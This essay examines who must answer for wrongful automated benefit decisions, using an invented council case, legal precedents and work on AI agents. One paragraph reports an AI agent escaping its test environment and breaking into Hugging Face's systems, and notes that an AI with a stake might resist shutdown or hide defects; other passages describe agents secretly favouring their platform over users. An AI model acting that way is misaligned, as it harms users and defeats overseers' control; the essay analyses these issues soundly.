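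Another objection is that people are opaque too. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that critics may be applying a double standard, demanding explanations from machines that human decision-makers often can't give. This objection mostly doesn't apply to duties of consideration, because they bind the decision-maker whatever tool she uses. An officer who deferred to a score would break them, and so would one who stopped payments on a hunch. If anything, the objection shows that some human decisions are worse than people assume.

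### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* begins with what the affected person needs to be able to do. It describes IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers for dismissal. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

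Vredenburgh thinks a right has to meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, it must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and the burdens it imposes must be tolerable to everyone. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their lives around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. She limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. A housing support office is a clear example.

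Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of unfairness would be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal regulator. The friend's hint was enough in his case, but Vredenburgh asks what would have happened to applicants with the same score whose fathers were not lawyers, since most would not have known that there was anything to complain about.

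The explanation she has in mind is fairly modest. It states the rule and the main reasons for having it, and, for people planning ahead, gives general information about what tends to bring about the outcome they want. The council might tell the care worker:

> We compare the household you declared with records from other sources. If those records suggest that another adult with an income lives with you, we may stop your support, because that income would reduce what you are entitled to.

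Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers need only describe their rules at a high level, because tailoring an explanation to each person would be useful but expensive. A general explanation is cheap but might be useless, so she adds that free experts should help people use it. She cites an Australian welfare system that calculated fortnightly income by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Anyone with seasonal work could see from this general method alone why the system's debt notices might be wrong.

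The example is a good one, but the fault there was in the method, which was simple arithmetic, while the fault in the council's case is in a single record. The general explanation might well make the care worker think of her former lodger, a connection no one at the council has made. It would be much less useful to a claimant who had never had a lodger and whose record had been mixed up with a stranger's. Vredenburgh borrows a useful distinction from Kathleen Creel between knowing a system's general rules and knowing how it handled one input. Only the second kind of knowledge would reveal the stranger's record.

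Explaining a complex score with a simpler model can also fail the people who most need an explanation. Vredenburgh mentions building a simple model and testing whether its outputs match those of the original. If the two agreed on 97% of the council's 40,000 claims, they would still disagree on 1,200. Those could include all 1,176 people whom the score wrongly flagged, and the simple model would then misdescribe how the score treated them.

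### Three harder tests

A later version of the score might catch all 800 overpaid claims and wrongly flag only eight correct ones, but work in a way that nobody, including the provider, can explain. Grant, Behrends and Basl count accuracy among the duties of consideration, so the council would have gone a long way towards meeting them. It still couldn't tell whether the score relies on evidence it shouldn't. Vredenburgh would ask how the eight are supposed to get their money back. They would be in one way worse off than before, because if everyone flagged protested, 99% of the protests would come from people the council really had overpaid, and officers would soon stop believing any of them.

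Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that a reliable system can also undermine people's autonomy by hiding ways they could affect its results. One of the eight might be able to clear herself by correcting an old address, but never find this out. Engineers may respond by adding data so that the score fits each person more closely. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) calls this individualisation and treats it as only one part of what people are entitled to. It can also go wrong, as in the care worker's case, where the household records were extra data about her as an individual but described somebody who had moved out.

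The next test is a correct decision made for a bad reason. A man has savings that disqualify him from support, but the score flags him because of his foreign surname. The council finds the savings and stops his payments. It owes him no money, but on Grant, Behrends and Basl's account it has still wronged him if it should not have used his surname as evidence. We can use Jonker's theory to check this intuition by asking whether an apology would make sense. It seems to me that an apology to him for using his surname would make sense, even though the payments should stay stopped.

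Vredenburgh's view handles this case less well. She argues that people do not usually need to know the motives behind a particular decision to hold the decision-maker to account. So the council could truthfully explain that people with savings above the limit do not qualify, and give good reasons for the limit, without ever telling the man about the surname. She could reply that he also has a right to know the rules for choosing whom to investigate. That would work if the council knew those rules, but it may not know them if the score is opaque.

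In a final case, a mother loses her support by mistake, and she and her two children lose their home. The children never applied for anything, and the council never made a decision about them, so it isn't obvious that duties of consideration towards decision-subjects cover them. Informed self-advocacy is also of little use to a six-year-old. But if the council made the children homeless through carelessness, it surely wronged them, for the same reason that the arsonist wrongs Stephanie. It owed them ordinary care not to cause serious harm that it could foresee.

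It is unclear exactly how far this duty extends. The landlord loses rent too, and the council could have foreseen that, but his complaint seems to be against his tenant. Foreseeable harm therefore can't be the whole test. The children have more at stake than the landlord and can't protect themselves. Those seem the right considerations, though they are imprecise. The children are also owed something different from what their mother is owed. She needs the reasons so that she can dispute them, while they mostly need somebody to have considered the effect of an eviction before risking one.

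### Fewer errors instead of reasons

Most claimants would prefer a correct payment to an excellent explanation of a wrong one. Several critics build on this idea. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the usual reasons for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) ends with the question of whether people should have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

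Calibration alone would not help the care worker. A score is well calibrated if about 35% of the cases it rates as 35% likely to be overpayments really are overpayments. If the provider labelled every one of the council's flags "35% likely to be overpaid", the labels would be almost exactly right, but the council would still be stopping the support of 1,176 people whose claims were correct. A right to good outcomes would also have to cover what the council does with the score.

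Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, make the broadest case against a right to an explanation. They argue that each of the main versions of the right is superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They also think that defenders demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable uses of science in policy. They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

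If the council counts errors but not corrections, it could choose the wrong system. Suppose it could replace its present score with an opaque one that wrongly stopped only 400 payments, but whose flags nobody could explain or successfully dispute. Or it could keep the present score and tell everyone whose payment is stopped the specific ground for the decision. If that let 90% of the 1,176 people wrongly stopped get their support back, about 118 would remain wrongly without it, compared with 400 under the opaque score. The present score would leave fewer people wrongly without support as long as more than about 66% got it back. But it would interrupt support for more people, so the choice also depends on how long corrections take.

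Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that better checks would catch the same mistakes without any explanation, and sometimes they would. But in the care worker's case, a more careful officer might have rechecked the same household record and found that it did list a second adult. The care worker is the one who knows for certain who lives in her flat. The officer could have phoned her and asked whether anyone else lived there. Strictly speaking, that is a question rather than an explanation, but it would have told the care worker most of what she wanted to know and taken less time than either of her own calls.

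The critics are more persuasive about explanations of the whole system. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes justifying the use of a model, which concerns everyone it might be used on, from contesting a single decision. Judging a model's reliability takes statistical training, and demonstrating it is a task for developers and the authorities who use the model. A validation report is a poor answer to claimants who want to know about their rent. Claimants are entitled to have someone competent examine the score, and to see the result if they wish.

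Despite the objection, the council still owes the claimant the specific reason it stopped her support, in a form she can dispute, because it took something important from her and she is well placed to know if the reason was wrong. This is narrower than a general right to know how software works. By the same argument, the council would owe almost nothing for a trivial decision, such as the order in which its website lists its leaflets. Whether the law gives her such a right and whether she is owed an answer when nobody was at fault are separate questions.

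### Starting from relationships

All of this treats the claimant as an individual with a claim against the council, whereas some writers begin with the relationships in which people already stand. One of them is Shawn Wilson, an Opaskwayak Cree scholar from Manitoba, with whom the term "relational accountability" is associated. His *Research Is Ceremony* (2008) describes an Indigenous approach to research in which relationships make people who they are. A researcher answers to all the relations that the work touches, including the participants, their community, the land and the ideas. This obligation applies to choosing the topic, gathering material, analysing it and presenting the results.

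The hardest part of this for the council would be choosing the topic. It decided to look for people it was overpaying. If it had asked claimants what was going wrong with housing support, it might have heard about people it was underpaying, or who had never managed to apply. Wilson also stresses reciprocity, so a council that used people's records to find its losses would owe them something in return, perhaps a search of the same records for money they were missing. The council would then treat the care worker's call as part of a continuing relationship rather than an interruption.

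Wilson's ideas need some caution when applied here, because he writes about research among people who share obligations, places and ceremonies. A council and 40,000 claimants, most of whom have never met, share less. A housing department that adopted his vocabulary but kept its two-minute approvals would change only how it describes its decisions.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, applies relational thinking to machine learning in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021). Her sources include Black feminist thought and Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". She objects to treating people as self-contained bundles of traits from which a model can predict their behaviour. She argues that designers should start with the people whom a system is likely to harm most, and should try to understand why a pattern exists before using it to make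 predictions. They must also keep reconsidering what is fair, she argues, because it changes with society.

Under Birhane's approach, the council would ask why it was overpaying 800 people. Suppose many of them worked irregular hours, and the form asked for a single monthly income. A better form would prevent some of the overpayments without flagging anyone. This seems to me the most useful practical suggestion in the relational literature, because it would lead the council to reconsider whether to buy the score at all, instead of how to adjust its settings. Some claimants would no doubt defraud even a well-designed scheme, so the council would still need to look for deliberate fraud.

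Iris Marion Young's social connection model deals with harms that have no single culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (published posthumously in 2011), she imagines a single mother, Sandy, whose building a developer has bought. Sandy cannot find a flat she can afford near her work. When she finds one farther out, the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, and she and her two children face homelessness. The people she deals with mostly act lawfully and decently. Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce such harms shares responsibility for changing those processes. This responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on factors such as their power over the processes, how much they benefit from them, and their ability to organise with others.

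On this model, the council, the provider and the data supplier would all share responsibility for how outdated household records pass between organisations. So would other councils that buy the same score, and they might do the most good by jointly refusing to renew their contracts until the supplier corrected its records. Young also includes the victims, since they have the greatest interest in change and often understand the problem best. The care worker would therefore share responsibility for reforming the system that stopped her support. This is a plausible description of how reform happens, but it is a lot to ask of someone who is behind with the rent.

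The obvious objection is that if everyone shares a duty, no particular person may have to answer for it. If the care worker phoned the council and heard that all participants in the housing data system shared responsibility for its outcomes, she would be no better off than with the provider's helpdesk. Martha Nussbaum argues in her foreword to Young's book that if people have a responsibility to act and never do, others must at some point be able to blame them for it. Otherwise they can keep promising to do better indefinitely.

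Young has a partial reply, because she meant her model to supplement ordinary liability. Where someone can trace a wrong to a particular party, that party remains liable for it. The council stopped the care worker's support, so it owes her reasons, a correction and an apology, however many others contributed to the mistake. Twenty other councils can help it clean up the data, but they don't share its duty to her. Sandy's case is harder, because the landlord may give her a good answer about the deposit, and the developer a good answer about the sale, and she would still have nowhere to live.

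## What passes to the machine when a decision is delegated, and what does not

The council owes the care worker reasons, a correction and an apology, but it gave most of the work of deciding about her to somebody else. An organisation that delegates a decision may hand over any of four things, and it can hand over some without the others.

The *task* is the work, here comparing 40,000 claims with household records and flagging those that look wrong. *Authority* is the power to change somebody's position, such as by stopping a payment. *Discretion* is the freedom to choose how to do the task or use the authority, for example which records to trust and how many false flags to accept. The *duty to answer* is the obligation to give the affected person reasons and deal with her reply.

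The council gave the task to the software and left the authority with the officer. The discretion was split three ways. Someone at the council accepted the 3%, the provider chose the household data, and the officer had only two minutes to use her own judgement. If the council let the system stop payments overnight, the software would also have the authority, at least in practice.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with the first three. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of asking someone to send a document by overnight mail for no more than $100. The sender has a task, authority to spend the money, and implied authority to pick a courier, because nobody can spell out every detail. If she spends $150 without good reason, she has to cover the extra $50 herself. That rule can't be applied to a program, which has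 no money and can't owe any.

Discretion is harder to hand to software than to a person. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that managers rely on what their staff have absorbed from training and colleagues, and can ask them whether they see why something matters. Neither method is reliable with an AI agent (a system that plans and acts towards a goal), so the person delegating has to write the background down. An experienced benefits officer knows that lodgers move out and that records lag behind, but the council probably never thought to tell the provider this.

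### Reporting to the council and answering to the claimant

A council that delegates a decision still has to answer to the claimant, and the delegate has to report to the council. Most work on overseeing AI agents concerns the delegate's reporting. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge set rules and values in advance, let the agent act, and then inspect its logs and revise the rules. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines low-priority requests. Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer for what the agent does, but she could review its log and improve the agent every week while a student whose request it declined still had no idea why.

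In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) tell a story about robots helping after an earthquake. One carrying supplies makes way for a rescue robot, takes another route, runs into an obstacle that isn't on its map and arrives hours late. By then, wounded people in the area are much worse. The operator asks the robot why it didn't request a new aerial survey. Its rules allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and sends a large drone with the supplies. The reporting works almost perfectly, since the exchange includes information, debate, judgement and a remedy. The wounded get their supplies, but nobody explains the delay to them or asks how it affected them.

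The council could build something similar, with an alarm that sounded if false flags rose above 3%. The care worker's case would never set it off, because the system meets its specification.

Good reporting by the provider still matters to her, because the council can't tell her about the lodger unless the provider tells the council. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* describes answerability as merely formal where the public can question an official but not the developer whose goals shaped the software. A council that bought a score without securing the right to see the reasons for it would be unable to give her the answers it owes her.

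### Why the duty to answer stays behind

The case for saying that the council still has to answer, however much it delegates, rests on three premises:

1. The council owes its answer to the claimant in particular.
2. Someone who owes a duty to a particular person cannot get rid of it by naming a substitute, unless that person agrees.
3. Software cannot take the duty over.

The council owes the person affected an account of a decision like the stopped payment, as the previous section argued, but this isn't true of every automated decision. Software that times traffic lights affects thousands of drivers, and the council may owe the public an account of it without owing one to any particular driver. One sign that the care worker's case is different is that nobody but the care worker can excuse the council from giving an account. The audit committee could tell the head of benefits to skip a quarterly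 report, because the report is for the committee, but it couldn't tell her to ignore claimants.

A substitute can settle a debt, but naming one doesn't release the debtor. If I owe you £50 and my brother hands you the money, the debt is gone, whether or not you agreed to the arrangement. But if I tell you that my brother will pay and he doesn't, you can still come to me. Similarly, English contract law requires the creditor's consent before another debtor can take the original debtor's place. This protects creditors from being left with a debtor who has no money or can't be found.

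So other people can *perform* the council's duty to answer. A call centre or the provider's helpdesk could do it by giving the care worker the specific reason and acting on her reply. An apology is an exception, because the provider can't be sorry on the council's behalf. If the helpdesk sends her away, the council still owes her an answer.

Legislation is an exception to the claim about substitutes. If Parliament merged the council into a larger one, it could transfer the old council's duties to the new one without asking claimants, which the council can't do by itself. Claimants can also consent to a transfer, but the council shouldn't treat a ticked box as consent if people ticked it because they needed money for rent.

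The first two premises settle the ordinary case. The council named a substitute, but the care worker never agreed and no law released the council, so the council still has the duty. Whether software could take over the duty matters only if she agrees or a law assigns the duty to the software.

### The school swimming lesson

English law already treats some duties this way. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. Essex County Council was responsible for her school but did not employ the swimming teacher or the lifeguard, who were supplied by a contractor, Beryl Stopford. The girl argued that the council would be liable for any negligence by the teacher or lifeguard. Two courts rejected her argument before any trial, but the UK Supreme Court accepted it in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013),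 also known as *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association*.

Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, explained that people can usually delegate the work that a duty of this kind requires, "but the duty itself remains the defendant's". Lawyers call this a non-delegable duty, which is slightly misleading. He quoted Lord Blackburn, who held in 1881 that someone with such a duty may get an indemnity from his contractor, but "cannot thereby relieve himself from liability to those injured". A council can therefore arrange for its contractor to bear the final cost, but the injured person doesn't have to claim against the contractor.

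Lord Sumption listed five features that distinguish these cases, leaving aside older cases about dangerous work. The table applies the features to the swimming lesson and the stopped payment.

| Feature | The pupil | The care worker |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is especially vulnerable, or depends on the defendant for protection from injury | Yes, she was ten | Partly: she depends on the council for money, but not for her physical safety |
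| An earlier relationship puts her in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and implies a positive duty to protect her | Yes, during school hours | Probably not: the council pays her support but doesn't look after her |
| She has no control over how the defendant performs its obligations | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant has delegated part of that duty, along with its custody or care of her | Yes, the lesson | Only in part: checking claims is the council's job, but it has no custody to hand over |
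| The third party was negligent in doing that very job | She alleged so | Unclear: people at the provider may have been careless, but the score itself cannot be |

The care worker would probably lose if she relied on custody alone. Lord Sumption mentioned a closer comparison, in which a statute requires a body to carry out a function and the body entrusts the work to someone else. A law requiring the council to pay housing support might fit, but she would still have to show that it allowed individuals to sue for damages. *Woodland* also concerns care rather than explanation, so a council could compensate her for carelessly stopping her housing support without ever mentioning the lodger.

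The reasoning does carry over. Lord Sumption noted that parents must send their children to school and generally know nothing about the school's contractors, whereas the school can check them. The care worker is in much the same position with the provider. Lady Hale imagined three girls injured in similar swimming lessons, one at a fee-paying school, another at a school that employs its own swimming teachers, and the third at a state school that uses a contractor. She thought ordinary people would be baffled if only the third girl couldn't sue her school. It would be just as odd if a claimant could get reasons from a council that used its own staff to find overpayments, but not from one that bought a score.

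### When hiring a contractor does shift responsibility

Still, hiring someone competent often shifts responsibility. If you choose a reputable removal firm and its driver dents your neighbour's car, your neighbour generally has to claim against the firm. Lord Sumption said that this remains the rule and that non-delegable duties are exceptional. He approved an earlier decision that an education authority wasn't liable for the negligence of a taxi firm that drove children to school, because the authority's duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport.

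This rule doesn't help the council much. The removal driver dented the car, but the council itself stopped the care worker's payment, after buying a score from a firm. The rule also depends on the injured person having a contractor to claim against, and here the provider says it has no dealings with her. Above all, the rule concerns who pays for the contractor's negligence. Even if you owe nothing for the dent, your neighbour could still reasonably ask which firm you hired and whether you told the driver about the narrow street.

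The objection is right about organisations that really do only arrange a service. Suppose the council funds an independent charity to run a hardship scheme, and the charity's software turns someone down. The charity owes that person the reasons, and the council mainly has to answer for choosing and funding the charity. This distinction between arranging a service and providing it gives organisations an incentive to recast what they do as arranging. The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued in 1956 that only the person at fault should be liable, partly because contractors were often richer than their clients. Lady Hale replied that large organisations may now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. A court would be harder to mislead if it looked at the job Parliament had given the council rather than at the wording of the council's contracts.

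### Officials who act as the minister

Parliament gives powers to "the Secretary of State", who could not read every file. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a factory, Lord Greene accepted that ministers normally act through "responsible officials of the department" (quoted in Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*). Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, explains that the official acts as the minister's alter ego, so the law treats the official's decision as the minister's own and not as a delegated one.

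Officials may therefore have the task, the authority and the discretion, while the minister remains answerable for all of it. In *Regina v Secretary of State for the Home Department ex parte Oladehinde*, Lord Griffiths described the official as someone "for whom he accepts responsibility", and added that Parliament can require a minister to decide in person. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court found such a requirement in the case of the Northern Irish politician Gerry Adams. It ruled that his detention in the 1970s was unlawful because the Secretary of State had not personally authorised it, and quashed his convictions, as Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020) reported.

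In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) warns against assuming that a program can be treated as one more official. He thinks that neither *Carltona* nor a statutory power to delegate to a human necessarily covers an automated system. Councils delegate to their officers under statute, so this affects the invented council too. The software would not be accountable for the decision whether or not courts extended these rules to it. If they did, its output would count as the minister's or the council's own decision. If they didn't, a decision that software made alone might be unlawful, because nobody with the power to make it had done so.

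Officials can't legally delegate some of their discretion. Public bodies with a discretionary power must be willing to consider the individual case, and they act unlawfully if they follow a policy blindly or rubber-stamp someone else's advice. Sales suggests that this may limit AI to an advisory role in such decisions, such as flagging cases for a human to examine properly. The council's officer, who approved 1,816 flags in a row, would have trouble showing that she had exercised any discretion. But Sales also sees value in applying a policy consistently, which software can do better than a tired official.

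Sales (2024) also says in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* that when a public body can't explain its own system, courts may have to presume that its decision was unlawful and order a human to take it again. At present, the council's ignorance of how the score works mostly counts against the care worker. Under this presumption it would count against the council, which would help her a good deal.

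### A letter that its sender had not read

An organisation might also deny that it had decided anything. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official typed details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent Pintarich a letter that the official never read. The office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest, if he paid by the end of January. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

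Two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) sided with the tax office. They agreed that Pintarich had relied on the natural reading of the letter, but held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had considered only when Pintarich would pay, so nobody had decided to waive the interest. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often.

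Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that such cases would stay rare. He noted that Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". The official had the authority to waive the interest and was doing his ordinary job, and Pintarich had no reason to suspect a mistake. In Kerr's view, an agency should not be able to disown what it has sent out in its own name because its official privately intended something else. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

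Applying the majority's test to the overnight stops would have the odd result that the more completely the council automated them, the less it would have decided, even though the care worker's rent would be just as late. The case doesn't quite establish this, because Pintarich wanted to hold the office to a favourable letter, whereas the care worker wants to undo a harmful act. The majority also accepted that their test might not suit every issue, and some Australian statutes expressly treat a computer's decision as the agency's own.

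The tax office did answer Pintarich in one sense, by telling him that the letter was an error and explaining why it would waive only part of the interest. So the case is about whether an organisation is bound by what its system produces, rather than whether it must account for that output. Kerr has the stronger argument even on that narrower question, because the office chose to use templates and not to check them, and it could have prevented the mistake far more easily than Pintarich could have discovered it.

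### Could a machine answer for itself?

Johnson holds that an algorithm can't be the actor, but some newer work treats AI as if it could be. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes a chain that starts when someone delegates a task to an AI agent, then follows much the same stages as Bovens's account, except that it ends with an update to the AI. Kun complains that people often can't question or sanction today's AI, as if the AI were the one that should answer. But when Kun describes how accountability would work, the forum questions "a responsible party", and the examples are developers, policymakers and companies.

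The two versions are quite different for the care worker. The provider might update the score to ignore old household records. That would be a good repair, but the score would lose nothing by it, and she would gain nothing until somebody restored her payment. Kun's own historical example is Magna Carta, which worked, as far as it did, because the king of England had something to lose. It let 25 barons confront him with his offences and use force if he didn't put them right.

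Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in accountability directly, by giving accounts, demanding them from other agents and learning from the results. The robots in their story do give useful accounts. Later, though, several mapping drones break down, and the operator is found to have postponed their maintenance to get more flights out of them, without consulting a technician. From then on, operators have to consult one. When the robots make mistakes they get new rules, but here a person has failed to do her job, and nobody in the story considers blaming a drone.

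*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a reason for this difference. A human operator tempted to take a shortcut knows that she may suffer for it later. An AI system can predict that a shortcut will cause trouble and still take it, because it has no career or reputation at stake and the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben discusses a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody directed each of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions, but OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced exploits, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. He argues that people who say the model "went rogue" are looking for accountability in the wrong place.

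One reply is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and regulators manage well by dealing with the airline and the manufacturer. DeBardeleben largely accepts this, but adds that an organisation's liability has to lead to limits and checks before the system acts, or it will matter only afterwards. He also considers giving AI systems a stake of their own, so that penalties could deter them. But a system that wanted to keep its position might hide its defects or resist being shut down, which would make it less likely to answer honestly.

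His argument is mainly about deterrence, but the care worker also needs other things. A retiring officer with nothing left to lose could still tell her the truth and restore her payment. Software could do much of this too. The council could give a chatbot access to her file and the power to restart payments, and at two in the morning it might serve her much better than the staff do. It would then be performing the council's duty, like the brother who hands over the £50. If it wrongly turned her down, she would need to be able to go to the council.

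The claim that software can't take over the duty is the part of the argument most likely to become outdated, because a future legislature might let software own assets and bear obligations. It is also the part that matters least, because the council would still have to answer unless the same law or the care worker released it from the duty.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

AI agents can also hand work to further agents. Suppose the council's agent sends the provider's agent a request to check a household, and the provider's agent forwards it to the data supplier's agent. The supplier's agent finds the lodger's record, with a note that nobody has confirmed it for two years. The note must be passed on three times to reach the officer. If each agent passes it on 90% of the time, independently of the others, the officer will miss the warning in about 27% of such cases.

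A longer chain of delegation doesn't transfer the duty. In *Woodland*, Essex passed the work to a contractor, who passed it to a swimming teacher, and Lord Sumption treated the extra link as irrelevant. A longer chain does make the duty harder to perform, because the council has to find out what happened several firms away. Delegation credentials, which record who authorised an agent to do what, may help it do so. Other parties in the chain can also acquire duties. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court let a job applicant argue that a software vendor had acted as the employers' agent.

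Riedl and Desai identify two weaknesses in how developers think about such agents. One concerns loyalty, since a human agent must act for the benefit of the person she represents. Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the platform that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper gets what he asked for and may never learn of the cheaper offer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes the related point that AI agents can fail their users without being self-interested, for instance by using confidential information for marketing. In the council's chain, the provider's agent might prefer a particular data supplier for commercial reasons. The council could not then truthfully tell the care worker why it had relied on that record.

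The other weakness concerns third parties, the people an agent deals with on someone's behalf. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), if the law always favoured the people agents represent, they could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, and nobody could rely on an agent. The Australian tax office did something similar when it kept Pintarich's payment and disowned the terms on which he had made it. Agency law also encourages agents to reveal whom they work for, because a third party who doesn't know can hold the agent personally liable for the deal. The threat of liability doesn't work on software, so Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they represent.

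For online shopping, they expect existing safeguards, such as banks that reverse mistaken payments, to catch many errors. The care worker is a different kind of third party because she didn't choose to deal with the council's agent, can't take her claim to another council, and has no bank that will reverse the stop for her. Disclosure would at least tell her whom to ask. Loyalty might make things worse for her, because the agent would be loyal to the council. If it detected that few claimants ever appeal, a perfectly loyal agent with orders to save money might stop every doubtful payment and wait for complaints.

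## Whether anyone must answer when no one was at fault

The care worker's case involved several faults: somebody signed a contract that allowed for 1,176 wrong flags, somebody set the two-minute reviews, and nobody phoned her. Suppose instead that the council takes far more care. It uses a score that keeps learning from the results of reviews, and officers spend half an hour on each flag, write to the claimant twice and wait a month before they stop any support. One week the score picks up a new pattern and flags the care worker. Her former lodger has just renewed a bank card at her address by mistake, so a second source seems to confirm the record. Both letters get lost in the post. The council wrongly stops her support, although everyone involved can show that they took reasonable care.

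### Matthias's responsibility gap

On one influential view, nobody is responsible for what happened to her. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues for it roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets this condition. The operator does if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer does if it has a flaw.
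3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So for some of the harm that such machines cause, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. If you burn your house down with a candle that works normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias thinks a manual transfers control from maker to user, because the user can learn from it what the device will do. Nobody can write such a manual for a device whose behavior changes over time.

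In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times across the building will eventually settle at a minimum, but could not have foreseen this wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. Matthias doesn't think we can give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

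The philosopher Trystan Goetze applies the argument to a refused loan in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. If no human approved the refusal, nobody controlled it, and if nobody can explain the system, nobody could have foreseen the refusal.

The third step establishes only that the council could not foresee that the score would flag the care worker. The council could still foresee roughly how many people the score would flag wrongly. Matthias considers this objection in a footnote and dismisses it on the grounds that knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best is no guarantee against errors. But a factory owner who knows that his machine injures about three workers in every hundred can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't know which three. Whoever chose to run the score at its error rate had both control and foresight, so any responsibility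 gap covers the particular mistake and not the policy behind it.

That still leaves the careful council, whose policy may have been defensible. Matthias notes that calling a person responsible might mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a fit target for reactions such as resentment and praise. It seems fair to resent someone for an outcome only if she controlled it. It is much less obvious that she must have controlled it before anyone may ask her about it.

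### Kiener's strict answerability

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, builds on that difference and concludes that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability, which he calls "strict" because it requires no fault. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty beforehand to guard against harm of that kind.

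The condition covers only people who had the duty and helped to cause the stopped payment. It excludes the former lodger, who helped to cause the stop but had no such duty, and an officer on leave that month, who had the duty but played no part in the stop. The officer who approved the flag meets both parts, however careful she was.

Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who hits and kills a child despite driving with complete care. Williams used the case to describe the special regret that people feel about something they did themselves, even when they were not to blame. Kiener adds that the driver has to answer to the child's family, because he caused the death and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. His answer can be short. He might say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. The family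 are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it, because they also need his assurance that he took their child's safety seriously.

The driver can clear himself of blame by showing that he took care. Under strict liability, by contrast, a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful she was. *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, the source of the earlier example of the damaged car, draws the same distinction within criminal law. Kiener's later book, *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), also draws on reverse burdens of proof, legal rules that make a defendant prove something that would clear her. A similar rule would help the care worker a good deal, because she could hardly show from outside that the council hadn't been careful. The council would instead have to show her that it had been.

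Kiener's argument that a blameless person can owe an answer starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to do something and fail to do it, the reason "does not evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and couldn't, has reason to take them tomorrow, make it up to them some other way, or at least apologise. The lorry driver had reason to avoid killing anyone and can no longer do so. Answering to the family is a large part of the next best thing, because dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would disrespect them and so harm them again.

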